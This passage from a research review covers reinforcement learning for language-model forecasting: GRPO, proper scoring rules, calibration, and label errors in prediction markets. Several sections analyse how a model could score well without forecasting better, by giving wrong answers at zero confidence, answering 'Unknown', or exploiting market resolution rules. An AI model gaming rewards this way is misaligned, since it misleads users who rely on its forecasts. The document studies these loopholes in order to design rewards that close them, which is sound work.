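3. **Reinforce.** The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of each rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Here the largest change is away from the reasoning that led to 20%.

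Without the second step, the update would make all four rollouts less likely, because every reward is negative. If all four rollouts give the same probability, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Every word in a rollout receives the same credit, so a sound argument inside a bad forecast also becomes less likely. To keep each update small, GRPO limits how much the probability of a piece of text can change and penalizes drift from the previous version of the model. The original algorithm also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. Forecasting researchers now usually leave this step out because it makes models overconfident.

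### Why good reasoning sometimes loses

A correct answer in mathematics always earns the full reward, but the reward for a forecast also depends on luck. Suppose the true chance of the rate cut was 70%, so the rollout that said 70% was exactly right. The table gives the advantages of the same four rollouts for both outcomes.

| Stated probability | Advantage if the cut happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average at a true chance of 70% |
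|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.215 | −0.385 | +0.035 |
| 70% | +0.135 | −0.065 | +0.075 |
| 60% | +0.065 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| 20% | −0.415 | +0.385 | −0.175 |

When the cut happens, the overconfident forecast of 90% gets the strongest encouragement. When it doesn't, three times in ten, the update discourages the accurate forecast and favors the worst one. The accurate forecast gets the most encouragement only on average. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) likewise notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate. Removing the luck of individual outcomes takes more questions, not more rollouts per question, because all rollouts on a question share the same outcome.

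Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), measured how much this noise hurts. Levy took the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in three ways. Levy rewarded the first version for getting close to the right answer. For the second, Levy replaced each answer with a random target of 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so a problem with the answer 60 had a target of 100 six times in ten. Levy rewarded the third only for formatting its answer properly.

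After 512 problems, the model trained on right answers solved about 75% and the one trained on format alone about 67.5%. The models trained on coin flips averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concluded that the noise usually does harm. But the gap to the format-only model is only one standard deviation, so a safer conclusion is that the model learned nothing useful from 512 coin flips. Levy's first two single runs gave opposite results, so a single training run is weak evidence on this question.

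Levy saw something similar with real events. Models trained on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy then replaced outcomes with market prices from the 512 most-traded Polymarket markets. The reward was the expected log score, treating the market price as the true probability. On this measure, where higher is better, the smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

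That result shows that a small model can learn to agree with the market, which is different from learning to predict events. This training rewards the model for matching the market's accuracy but not for exceeding it, and it requires an active market for every training question. Levy also used the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and wrote in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

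*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) measured the effect of that division. The experiment simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a hidden rate of Yes answers, and drew each answer once at that rate. A minimal model had to learn what probability to state for each category. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, known as the expected calibration error, was 0.24 with the original GRPO, because the model moved to the most extreme probabilities available. Without the division, the gap was 0.002. When a real language model was trained to predict the results of gene experiments, the gap was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

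A model can therefore learn true probabilities from single outcomes, at least under favorable conditions. In the simulation, about 500 questions shared each hidden rate, so luck averaged out within each category. Real forecasting questions rarely repeat, so a model benefits from thousands of them only if what it learns from one question applies to others, for example that announced deadlines often slip.

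### Gains on yes/no questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained the same small version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and later on those plus 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. They picked a random forecast date for each Polymarket question and gave the model headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and saw each one only once because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, in which it learned the outcomes of particular questions. Long training caused some runs to produce gibberish or switch between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues deducted reward for such text.

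Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used fewer questions but wrote them without hindsight. They generated each question about a future event using only news articles available by a cutoff date. A separate model with access to later news determined the outcome. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, on 5,120 such questions, with four rollouts per question and the log score as the reward. All the test questions had later forecast dates than the training questions.

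*Forecasting with RL* is a recipe published by Thinking Machines, a company that offers model training as a service. It applies the same approach to newer models, using only 1,024 training questions from Prophet Arena.

| Model and test set | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Polymarket | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1 0.202, market price 0.151 |
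| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus | 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B, generated questions | 500 | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B 0.226 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Prophet Arena | 256 | 0.200 | 0.171 | Always giving the base rate 0.229 |
| GLM-5.3, Prophet Arena | 256 | 0.205 | 0.153 | Always giving the base rate 0.229 |

On the Polymarket questions, training closed about 40% of the gap between the small model and the market price. Adding 100,000 questions and combining seven forecasts per question also helped reach the final score of 0.190. The best score with 10,000 questions was 0.199. The final model's lead of 0.011 over o1, a leading model at the end of 2024, was barely statistically significant, and a GRPO-trained version that scored 0.192 was not significantly better than o1.

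Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share per question at the market price plus one cent. The trained model earned $52 on $433 of purchases and o1 earned $39, although both were less accurate than the market. Nearly all of the trained model's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. On questions where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance against it.

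Qwen3-32B's gain on Metaculus is the largest in the table, but the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time. Part of the gain may come from learning the base rate. If about 30% of the 293 Metaculus questions resolved Yes, which is roughly usual for the platform, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, achieving about half of the improvement. *Future-as-Label* doesn't include a constant forecast like this in its comparisons. It does include the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model, which scored 0.239 on Metaculus, so repeated sampling doesn't explain the gain.

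Sample size is less of a concern in the preference-training study. Its Brier scores varied across questions with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the standard error of an average over 293 questions would be about 0.012, far smaller than the gain of 0.068. The lead of about 0.03 over Qwen3-235B, a model with seven times as many weights, is less certain, though it appears in both test sets.

The Prophet Arena results include a base-rate forecast, and both newer models beat it before training, so their gains must come from more than learning how often markets resolve Yes. But with 256 questions, the scores fluctuate a lot during training. Qwen3.8-27B was back at 0.193, close to where it started, after 96 of the 128 training steps, and reached 0.171 only 16 steps later. Many of the questions also concern the same event, such as the possible results of one football match, so the test provides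 less evidence than 256 independent questions would.

### Gains on open-ended questions

Chandak and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on OpenForesight and the 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Each prompt included up to five news excerpts published at least a month before the question resolved. The model attempted each question eight times, and the reward combined a point for the right answer with the flipped Brier score. The final run took about 1,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and all the experiments together took about 20,000.

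Chandak and colleagues trained their model on the same questions five times, although Turtel and colleagues had found that repeated passes ruined theirs. Chandak and colleagues also saw no notable difference between chronological and random order. Neither team isolated why their results differed. Questions whose answers are names may be harder to memorize than yes/no questions, or the larger number of real events may help.

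The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, answered 302 held-out questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that were not in the training set. It had a better flipped Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many weights. It gave the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, but less often than some other large models.

With 302 questions and an accuracy of around 25%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the exact ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. The effect of training is clearer. The same method raised accuracy by 25 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning of this kind. Scores fell month by month, which Chandak and colleagues had expected because later events are harder to foresee. But only 47 of the questions resolved in August, and all the models answered the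 same ones, so a few hard questions could account for much of the decline.

Results on other test sets are mixed. On 86 questions from FutureX, a benchmark of future events, OpenForecaster-8B was more accurate than all the larger models by a wide margin, though with so few questions the margin of error is about 10 points either way. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it beat DeepSeek-R1 but was well behind gpt-oss-120b. Its lead over gpt-oss-120b therefore holds for questions that resemble its training data and may not extend to yes/no questions.

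Calibration also improved outside forecasting. Chandak and colleagues tested the model, without news articles, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which contain difficult exam questions. After training, its stated confidence matched its accuracy better on all three. A user could reduce invented answers by having the model answer "I do not know" whenever its confidence falls below 10%.

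The evidence on consistency is weaker. Chandak and colleagues checked whether the model's probabilities for related long-term questions contradict one another. Their main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of contradiction, but the detailed results in the appendix give 15% and 4%. When they checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the trained model did 46% worse on one measure and 37% worse on the other.

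Imitating a stronger model can still be useful preparation for reinforcement learning. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning that Grok 3 mini had written for 10,000 questions at a cost of $15. After reinforcement learning, the model had higher accuracy and much better calibration than OpenForecaster-8B, but a slightly worse flipped Brier score.

Ye and colleagues tried the OpenForecaster method on GLM-4.5-Air, with mixed results. The model's Brier score (summed over outcomes, lower is better) improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on 343 FutureX questions, but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their own test set of 230 events. In these tests the model had to search for its own evidence, whereas the OpenForecaster method trains on excerpts already chosen for it. The trained model used its search and reading tools about a third less often than the untrained one, so it may have gathered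 less information but used it better.

### Training with prepared research

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, ran a similar experiment with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and described it in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic first had AI agents research about 10,000 yes/no questions and stored their summaries. During training, the model read a question's summary and used tools to describe several scenarios for when the event might happen. The tools turned these scenarios into a probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score, with eight rollouts per question.

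On questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025, the model's baseline score (higher is better) rose from 38.6 to 45.8. This means the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. The higher score put the model slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes in the previous quarter, would have scored 22.3.

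The trained model improves substantially on the untrained one, but its narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro could be luck, since Mantic's post gives neither the number of test questions nor a margin of error. The training questions also ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test period, so the model may have learned about some of the tested events.

Mantic also trained the model without the research summaries and scenario tools. The model gained only 3 points instead of 7, and its final score was still below the 38.6 that the untrained model reached with both. The gain may have been smaller because a model with little information has fewer ways to tell events apart, so its rollouts contain less good reasoning to reinforce. Mantic removed the research and the tools together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

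Other researchers also train the model to search for evidence. Ye and colleagues' model learns to search a dated news archive, and *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents on questions that are still open. Every evening at 20:00, the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. The model searches the web and makes several forecasts for each question, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the rewards and updates the model's weights.

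Three open models improved in accuracy, probability scores and calibration over successive rounds. As in a live test, the answers can't leak. But the models practice only on events one day away, and skill at predicting tomorrow's temperature may be weak evidence of skill at predicting next year's election.

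## Which rewards make a model report its true belief?

### One point for being right

Models that learn mathematics through reinforcement learning usually get one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect this reward. A model that names the right election winner gets one point whether it stated 30% or 99% confidence. Answering "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

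In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a model's confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs in a third of the examples and both in another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

The one-point reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When Damani and colleagues then prompted the model for its confidence, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37, which equals the share of answers it got wrong. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave a confidence of about 100% for every answer would produce both results.

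On HotpotQA, the untrained model was also overconfident, with a gap of 0.53, so the reward merely failed to fix the problem. On six other sets of questions, the reward made the problem worse, increasing the gap from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%.

If a yes/no forecast earns a point for landing on the right side of 50%, a model that believes an event has a 60% chance of happening gets the same expected reward for reporting 60% or 99%. A proper scoring rule fixes this because the expected reward is highest when the model reports the probability it believes.

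### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

For a yes/no question, the negative Brier score is enough to reward a model for reporting its true belief. For an open-ended question, the model also chooses which answer to put a probability on, so with this reward alone it could name an answer that is certainly wrong, give it 0%, and receive a perfect score.

Damani and colleagues closed this loophole by adding the point for a right answer back in. The sum is the flipped Brier score that Chandak and colleagues use: 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer given with confidence c, and −c² for a wrong one. If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected reward is

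q² − (c − q)²

The second term is a penalty that is zero only when c = q. The remaining term, q², is largest for the most likely answer. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating that answer's real chance of being correct.

With this reward, the Qwen model was right on 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions, almost as often as with the one-point reward, and the gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.03. On the six other sets the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the one-point reward.

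Replacing the Brier score with the log score in this formula can reward deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the model gets one point for a right answer plus the log score of its confidence. If its best answer is 60% likely and it reports 60%, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so it scores higher whenever the best answer is less than about 65% likely. A bigger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the log score is unbounded. This would be a serious flaw, since the best answer to most open-ended forecasting questions is less than 65% likely. Yes/no questions aren't affected, because the model can't choose which event it assigns a probability to.

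### Why the model answered "Unknown"

A proper reward can still train a model poorly. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on OpenForesight with three rewards and compared the results on their 207 validation questions from *The Guardian*.

| Reward | Accuracy | Flipped Brier score (higher is better) | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer | Improved | Below 0, worse than stating no confidence at all | Not reported |
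| Flipped Brier score | Improved less | Much better | About 40% of samples |
| Sum of the two | Best | As good as with the flipped Brier score alone | About 4% of samples |

The model trained on the flipped Brier score alone answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 on about 40% of its attempts. The q² in the formula explains this. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess at 5% confidence has an expected reward of 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" at 0% has a reward of 0. The difference is too small to affect training much, so the model stops guessing on hard questions and rarely gets feedback on which guesses would have been right.

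The extra point raises the expected reward of the 5% guess to 0.0525, 21 times as much as before. Whatever answer the model gives, it still earns the most on average by stating its real chance of being right, because the extra point depends only on the answer.

With only 207 questions, small differences in accuracy between the rewards could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 40% to 4% is far too large for that, and the arithmetic explains it. For yes/no questions, Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone because every forecast already addresses the right question.

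The model's answers to one validation question show it learning to hedge. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model predicted South Korea with 85% confidence because an article mentioned a 25% tariff on Samsung phones. Midway through the answers that Chandak and colleagues show, it still predicted South Korea, but with 60% confidence. Later it switched to a different wrong answer with 30% confidence. It never predicted India, but its penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09.

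On another question, about which Australian state a storm would hit, the partly trained model discussed the Brier score in its explanation and concluded that it should be honest about its confidence. It gave a 60% probability to Victoria, the correct answer. A later version of the model gave 60% to Queensland, which was wrong. Learning to state honest probabilities doesn't guarantee a better answer on any particular question.

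Other researchers doubt that one reward should train both accuracy and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and proposes training the two separately. Its method matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration in its tests. Its argument is compatible with the proof of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible behavior, not how training approaches it. In their own experiment, combining the goals lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point.

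### Brier or log?

On yes/no questions, both the Brier score and the log score reward honest probabilities, so the choice depends on how well they work in training. Mantic tried both on gpt-oss-120b and reported in its post for Thinking Machines that training was more stable with the Brier score. It suggested this may be because the Brier score is bounded. The log score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a few of them can dominate an update averaged over many questions.

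Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared proper scores more systematically in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 yes/no questions made from news events, changing only the proper score used as the reward. They used the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The beta family lets the trainer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. They tested each model on 965 other questions.

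| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, and the log and Brier rewards improved it by almost the same amount. Beta(8,8) was clearly the weakest. About 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, so most good forecasts on them were well below 50%, where Beta(8,8) gives little weight to errors.

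The models trained with the log and Brier rewards reached similar scores in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), more information (better separation of events that will happen from those that won't) and less noise (random scatter). The Brier reward gave the larger gain in information, and the log reward reduced noise more. This suggests using the log reward when someone will act on a single forecast, and the Brier reward when several forecasts can be averaged to reduce the noise.

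The evidence for that advice is limited. Turtel and colleagues trained once with each of the five rewards, then repeated only the log and Brier runs with three random seeds. The small differences in overall score changed with the seed, but the contrast between information and noise persisted. They also didn't tune settings separately for each reward, so a reward that needs a different learning rate would look worse than it is.

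Turtel and colleagues' log reward did not show the instability that Mantic reported, possibly because they limited the probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which kept the reward from falling below about −6.9. Ye and colleagues show that a log score is no longer proper if the trainer puts a floor only under the probability of the outcome that occurred. With a floor of 0.1%, forecasts of 0% and 0.1% score the same when the event happens, but 0% scores slightly higher when it doesn't. The best forecast for any event with a true chance below about 0.27% is then 0%. Limiting the forecast itself at both ends, as Turtel and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

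### How GRPO breaks a proper reward

A proper score isn't enough to make a model report its true belief, because standard GRPO changes the reward before using it. Subtracting the group's average reward preserves the incentive to report truthfully, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes it.

Suppose a yes/no event has a true chance q, and the model's forecasts of it all lie close to an average m. Consider one forecast that is higher than the average by a small amount d. If the event happens, its Brier reward beats the group's average by about 2(1 − m)d. If the event doesn't happen, its reward falls short by about 2md. The expected advantage is

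q × 2(1 − m)d − (1 − q) × 2md = 2d(q − m)

Training favors higher forecasts when m is below q and lower ones when m is above q. At m = q it favors neither, so the forecasts settle at the true chance.

Now include the division. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of s, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − m)s when the event happens and 2ms when it doesn't. Dividing by these cancels every factor that contains m, and the expected advantage becomes

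q × d/s − (1 − q) × d/s = (2q − 1) × d/s

Training now pushes forecasts toward 100% when q is above one half and toward 0% when q is below one half, whatever the current forecast is.

For example, if an event has a true chance of 20% and a model makes three forecasts of 15%, 20% and 25%, the average forecast is correct, so training should not change it.

| Forecast | Expected advantage without the division | Expected advantage with the division |
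|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.0008 | +0.69 |
| 20% | +0.0017 | +0.09 |
| 25% | −0.0008 | −0.78 |

Without the division, training encourages only the correct forecast. With it, training strongly favors 15% over 20%. Once the forecasts fall to around 15%, the same calculation favors 10%, and so on toward zero.

Rare outcomes need to count for more if the model is to report its true belief. An event with a 20% chance happens only a quarter as often as it fails to happen. When it does happen, the rewards for forecasts near 20% are spread about four times as widely, so each occurrence pushes the forecasts four times as hard, and the two effects balance. Dividing by the spread removes this balance by giving every question the same weight, so the more common outcome determines which way the forecasts move. The model then has no reason to stop short of certainty, just as if it earned a point for being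 on the right side of 50%.

The result doesn't depend on the Brier score. The log score has different spreads, but the division cancels them in the same way.

Bereket and Leskovec showed this for yes/no outcomes in 2025, mainly with the log score, and found the same pattern with the Brier score. In their experiments, the division made the models badly calibrated but barely changed their accuracy, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In the simulation, models trained with and without the division were both on the correct side of 50% for about 75% of the questions. In the gene experiments, the figures were 67% with it and 68% without it.

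Proximal Policy Optimization and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, two reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the spread of rewards in a group, also produced well-calibrated models. Bereket and Leskovec found no harm from GRPO's limit on how much each update can change the model, which leaves the division as the cause of GRPO's poor calibration.

### The tilted target

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues extended the result to questions with any number of outcomes. Let q(k) be the true chance of outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would get if outcome k occurred. With the division, each update moves the forecasts toward a distorted target in which the probability of outcome k is proportional to

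q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the true probabilities only if the rewards have the same spread for every outcome.

For a yes/no question with closely grouped forecasts, the formula gives target odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current average forecast. At a true chance of 20%, the true odds are 1 to 4. If the model currently forecasts 20%, the target odds are 1 to 16, or about 5.9%. If the model reached that forecast, the next target would be 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. Real updates take much smaller steps in the same direction.

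The formula also shows why the damage can take time to appear. If the forecasts center on 50%, their odds are 1 to 1 and the target is correct. Bereket and Leskovec found that the division did little harm when forecasts were spread evenly over the whole range. Once forecasts had gathered around the true chance of 70%, it favored overconfident ones, and this bias grew as the forecasts became more extreme.

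With three or more outcomes, the distortion makes the forecast overconfident if more likely outcomes have smaller reward spreads. Otherwise it can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

The derivation assumes very large groups and rollouts that all work from the same evidence. Ye and colleagues met neither condition exactly, because they used 16 rollouts per group and let each one search for its own articles. They therefore tested the prediction directly by training GLM-4.5-Air four times, using the Brier score and the log score as the reward, each with and without the division. They kept everything else the same within each pair.

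| Reward | Division by the spread | Brier score, summed over outcomes (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on the same test set, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Both scores, including the one not used as the reward, deteriorated further as training went on. The outcome that the model rated most likely was correct on about the same share of questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Almost all of the loss came from poor calibration, as the forecasts had become too extreme.

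In the Brier pair, the model trained with the division also produced many more invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score. These can't explain the gap, because it was nearly the same in the log pair, where the numbers of invalid forecasts were almost equal, and it remained in both pairs when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts. Their margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. Its direction is not in much doubt, because the loss appears with both rewards, matches the derivation and agrees with the earlier yes/no experiments.

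Turtel and colleagues leave out the division and also drop GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With the penalty, the best forecast under the training objective is a compromise between the true probability and the reference model's forecast. Chandak and colleagues keep a small penalty and still get much better calibration, so the penalty seems to distort forecasts far less than the division does.

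### When a single outcome is too noisy

Even a proper score that the algorithm leaves intact can fail in practice. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to estimate a team's chance of winning during NFL (American football) games. Rewarding each estimate according to who won didn't work, because the result of one game was too noisy a target and the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning.

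They replaced the game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations, which removes most of the luck. They also avoided training on the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding the reasoning text from the update. With direct answers, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. Excluding the reasoning text preserved explanations that led to the stated forecast.

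The historical win rate is available only because football games repeat, and most forecasting questions don't. Training on single outcomes can still work, as the comparison by Turtel and colleagues shows. It may have failed on football because every play in a game shares the same final result, so thousands of training examples may contain only a few hundred independent outcomes.

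## How can a forecaster score well without forecasting?

A proper reward makes a model report its true belief about whatever the score measures. The score compares the forecast with an outcome that somebody recorded under a written rule, rather than with the event itself, and for open-ended questions another model decides whether the answer matches. Bosse and colleagues call forecasting "a robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence", which is close to true if the rules are clear, the records are right and nobody else's forecast is available to copy. Otherwise, a model can raise its score without forecasting better, as it can with logical leakage.

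### When the rule and the event come apart

In January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on Polymarket contracts about whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled the raid was not an invasion, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket ruled this way although President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country. The odds of Yes fell below 5%, and some users accused Polymarket of changing the meaning of the bet afterwards.

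A forecaster who expected the raid and still put a low probability on Yes did good work, because the question was about seizing territory and a forecaster should notice that. But the same forecast misleads anyone who reads only the headline. Suppose a company with staff in Caracas asks a model for the chance of an invasion and gets 3%. That may be well calibrated under the contract, but the company wanted to know whether there would be fighting in the city. Close reading becomes a loophole when the forecaster scores well because the resolution rule differs from the event the user has in mind, and the user doesn't know about the difference.

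Outcome-based training treats these cases the same, because the reward depends only on the recorded outcome. A model trained on thousands of market questions could learn how referees tend to rule and score better without knowing any more about the world. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes a related complaint about the markets themselves, accusing them of constantly gaming their resolution criteria at users' expense.

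A model can't just learn to read resolution rules strictly, because the narrow reading does not always win. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement, and Polymarket had a contract on whether they would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, the rules required an agreement that clearly signaled a lasting end to hostilities. With voting still under way, more than 99% of the voting power had backed Yes. In an earlier Iran market, traders agreed that a US rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet did not meet the criteria, and the price fell to nearly zero, but the ruling went against them. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) points out that a statistical test of trading skill would class those who bet on No as unskilled,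 although they were responding sensibly to public information about an ambiguous rule.

Polymarket settles most questions without a vote. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. After a challenge, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote. Wen, Zhou and Huang counted 558 disputed events among 140,582, or about 0.4%, in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). At that rate, even perfectly predicting the votes would barely change a forecaster's average score, though disputes are probably more common among big political questions.

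Language models can apparently predict the voters quite well. Wen and colleagues gave five models web search and 259 disputed events that had since been settled, and the best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final ruling on 90% of them. They relied on telling the models to search only for information from before the ruling, so some of that agreement may come from pages that report the ruling.

Questions with ambiguous rules are hard to identify and throw out in advance. Wen and colleagues showed models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and caught about a third of the disputed events. The researchers conclude that wording plays no decisive role in disputes. Another explanation is that ambiguity goes unnoticed until something happens that the rules don't clearly cover. "Will Zelenskyy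 wear a suit before July?" looks clear, but he then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers that did not obviously match, and a market with over $200 million of trading ended in a disputed No.

Some bad resolution rules can be spotted in advance. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of trading by language models, dropped a market that depended on a ranking of AI models, because the plausible rankings can disagree on the same day and the operator chooses which one counts. Forecasters can protect against the other bad rules by printing the resolution criteria beside every probability and asking separately about the event the user cares about.

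### Wrong labels

Suppose the records get 3% of outcomes wrong, in both directions equally. An event with a true chance of 1% then appears to happen 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 3.9% of the time. In general, if η is the error rate and p the true chance, the recorded frequency is

η + (1 − 2η)p

A proper scoring rule teaches the model to predict how often the recorded answer is Yes. Its forecast for a 50% event stays at 50%, but its forecast for a 99% event becomes 96.1%. The distortion is greatest for rare events, which the model rates as four times as likely as they are.

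The problem doesn't show up on a test set with the same errors, where a model that predicts 3.9% will beat one that correctly predicts 1%, by about 0.0009 on the Brier score and 0.025 on the log score. Paleka and colleagues analyzed a related case in which the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error rate is η, a forecaster who knows every true chance can still improve their log score by never predicting below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1/(1 + 2η). At a 3% error rate, those limits are 5.7% and 94.3%. The gain is under 0.002, which is too small to move a forecaster up a leaderboard, but it does reward excessive caution about near-certain events.

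Error rates of this size are realistic. Paleka and colleagues report that a 2024 pipeline that used an AI search engine to resolve its questions got 1 to 5% of them wrong. The roughly 5% error rate of Bosse and colleagues' automated system is based on four errors in 100 rechecked questions, so the true rate could be from 1.6% to 9.8%. Of the four, one marked Yes should have been No, one marked No should have been Yes, and two should have been canceled.

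However, real errors may not be symmetric. An agent that finds no report of an obscure event will tend to record No. If it misses 5% of the events that happened and makes no other mistakes, events with a 20% chance appear to happen 19% of the time, and events with a 1% chance appear to happen 0.95% of the time. The model then learns to forecast slightly too low at every probability, but it does not learn to hedge. Four errors are far too few to show which pattern is more common.

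Exchanges also settle some markets incorrectly. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* reproduces an email in which Kalshi told customers that it had settled a football market "in error" and would pay the difference. A dataset copied from the original settlements would contain the wrong answer. Sometimes two exchanges label the same event differently. The rapper Cardi B danced in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, but it was unclear whether she sang. Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* that Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No. Polymarket decided that she had performed, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). A dataset that combines both sources would label the same event both Yes and 0.26.

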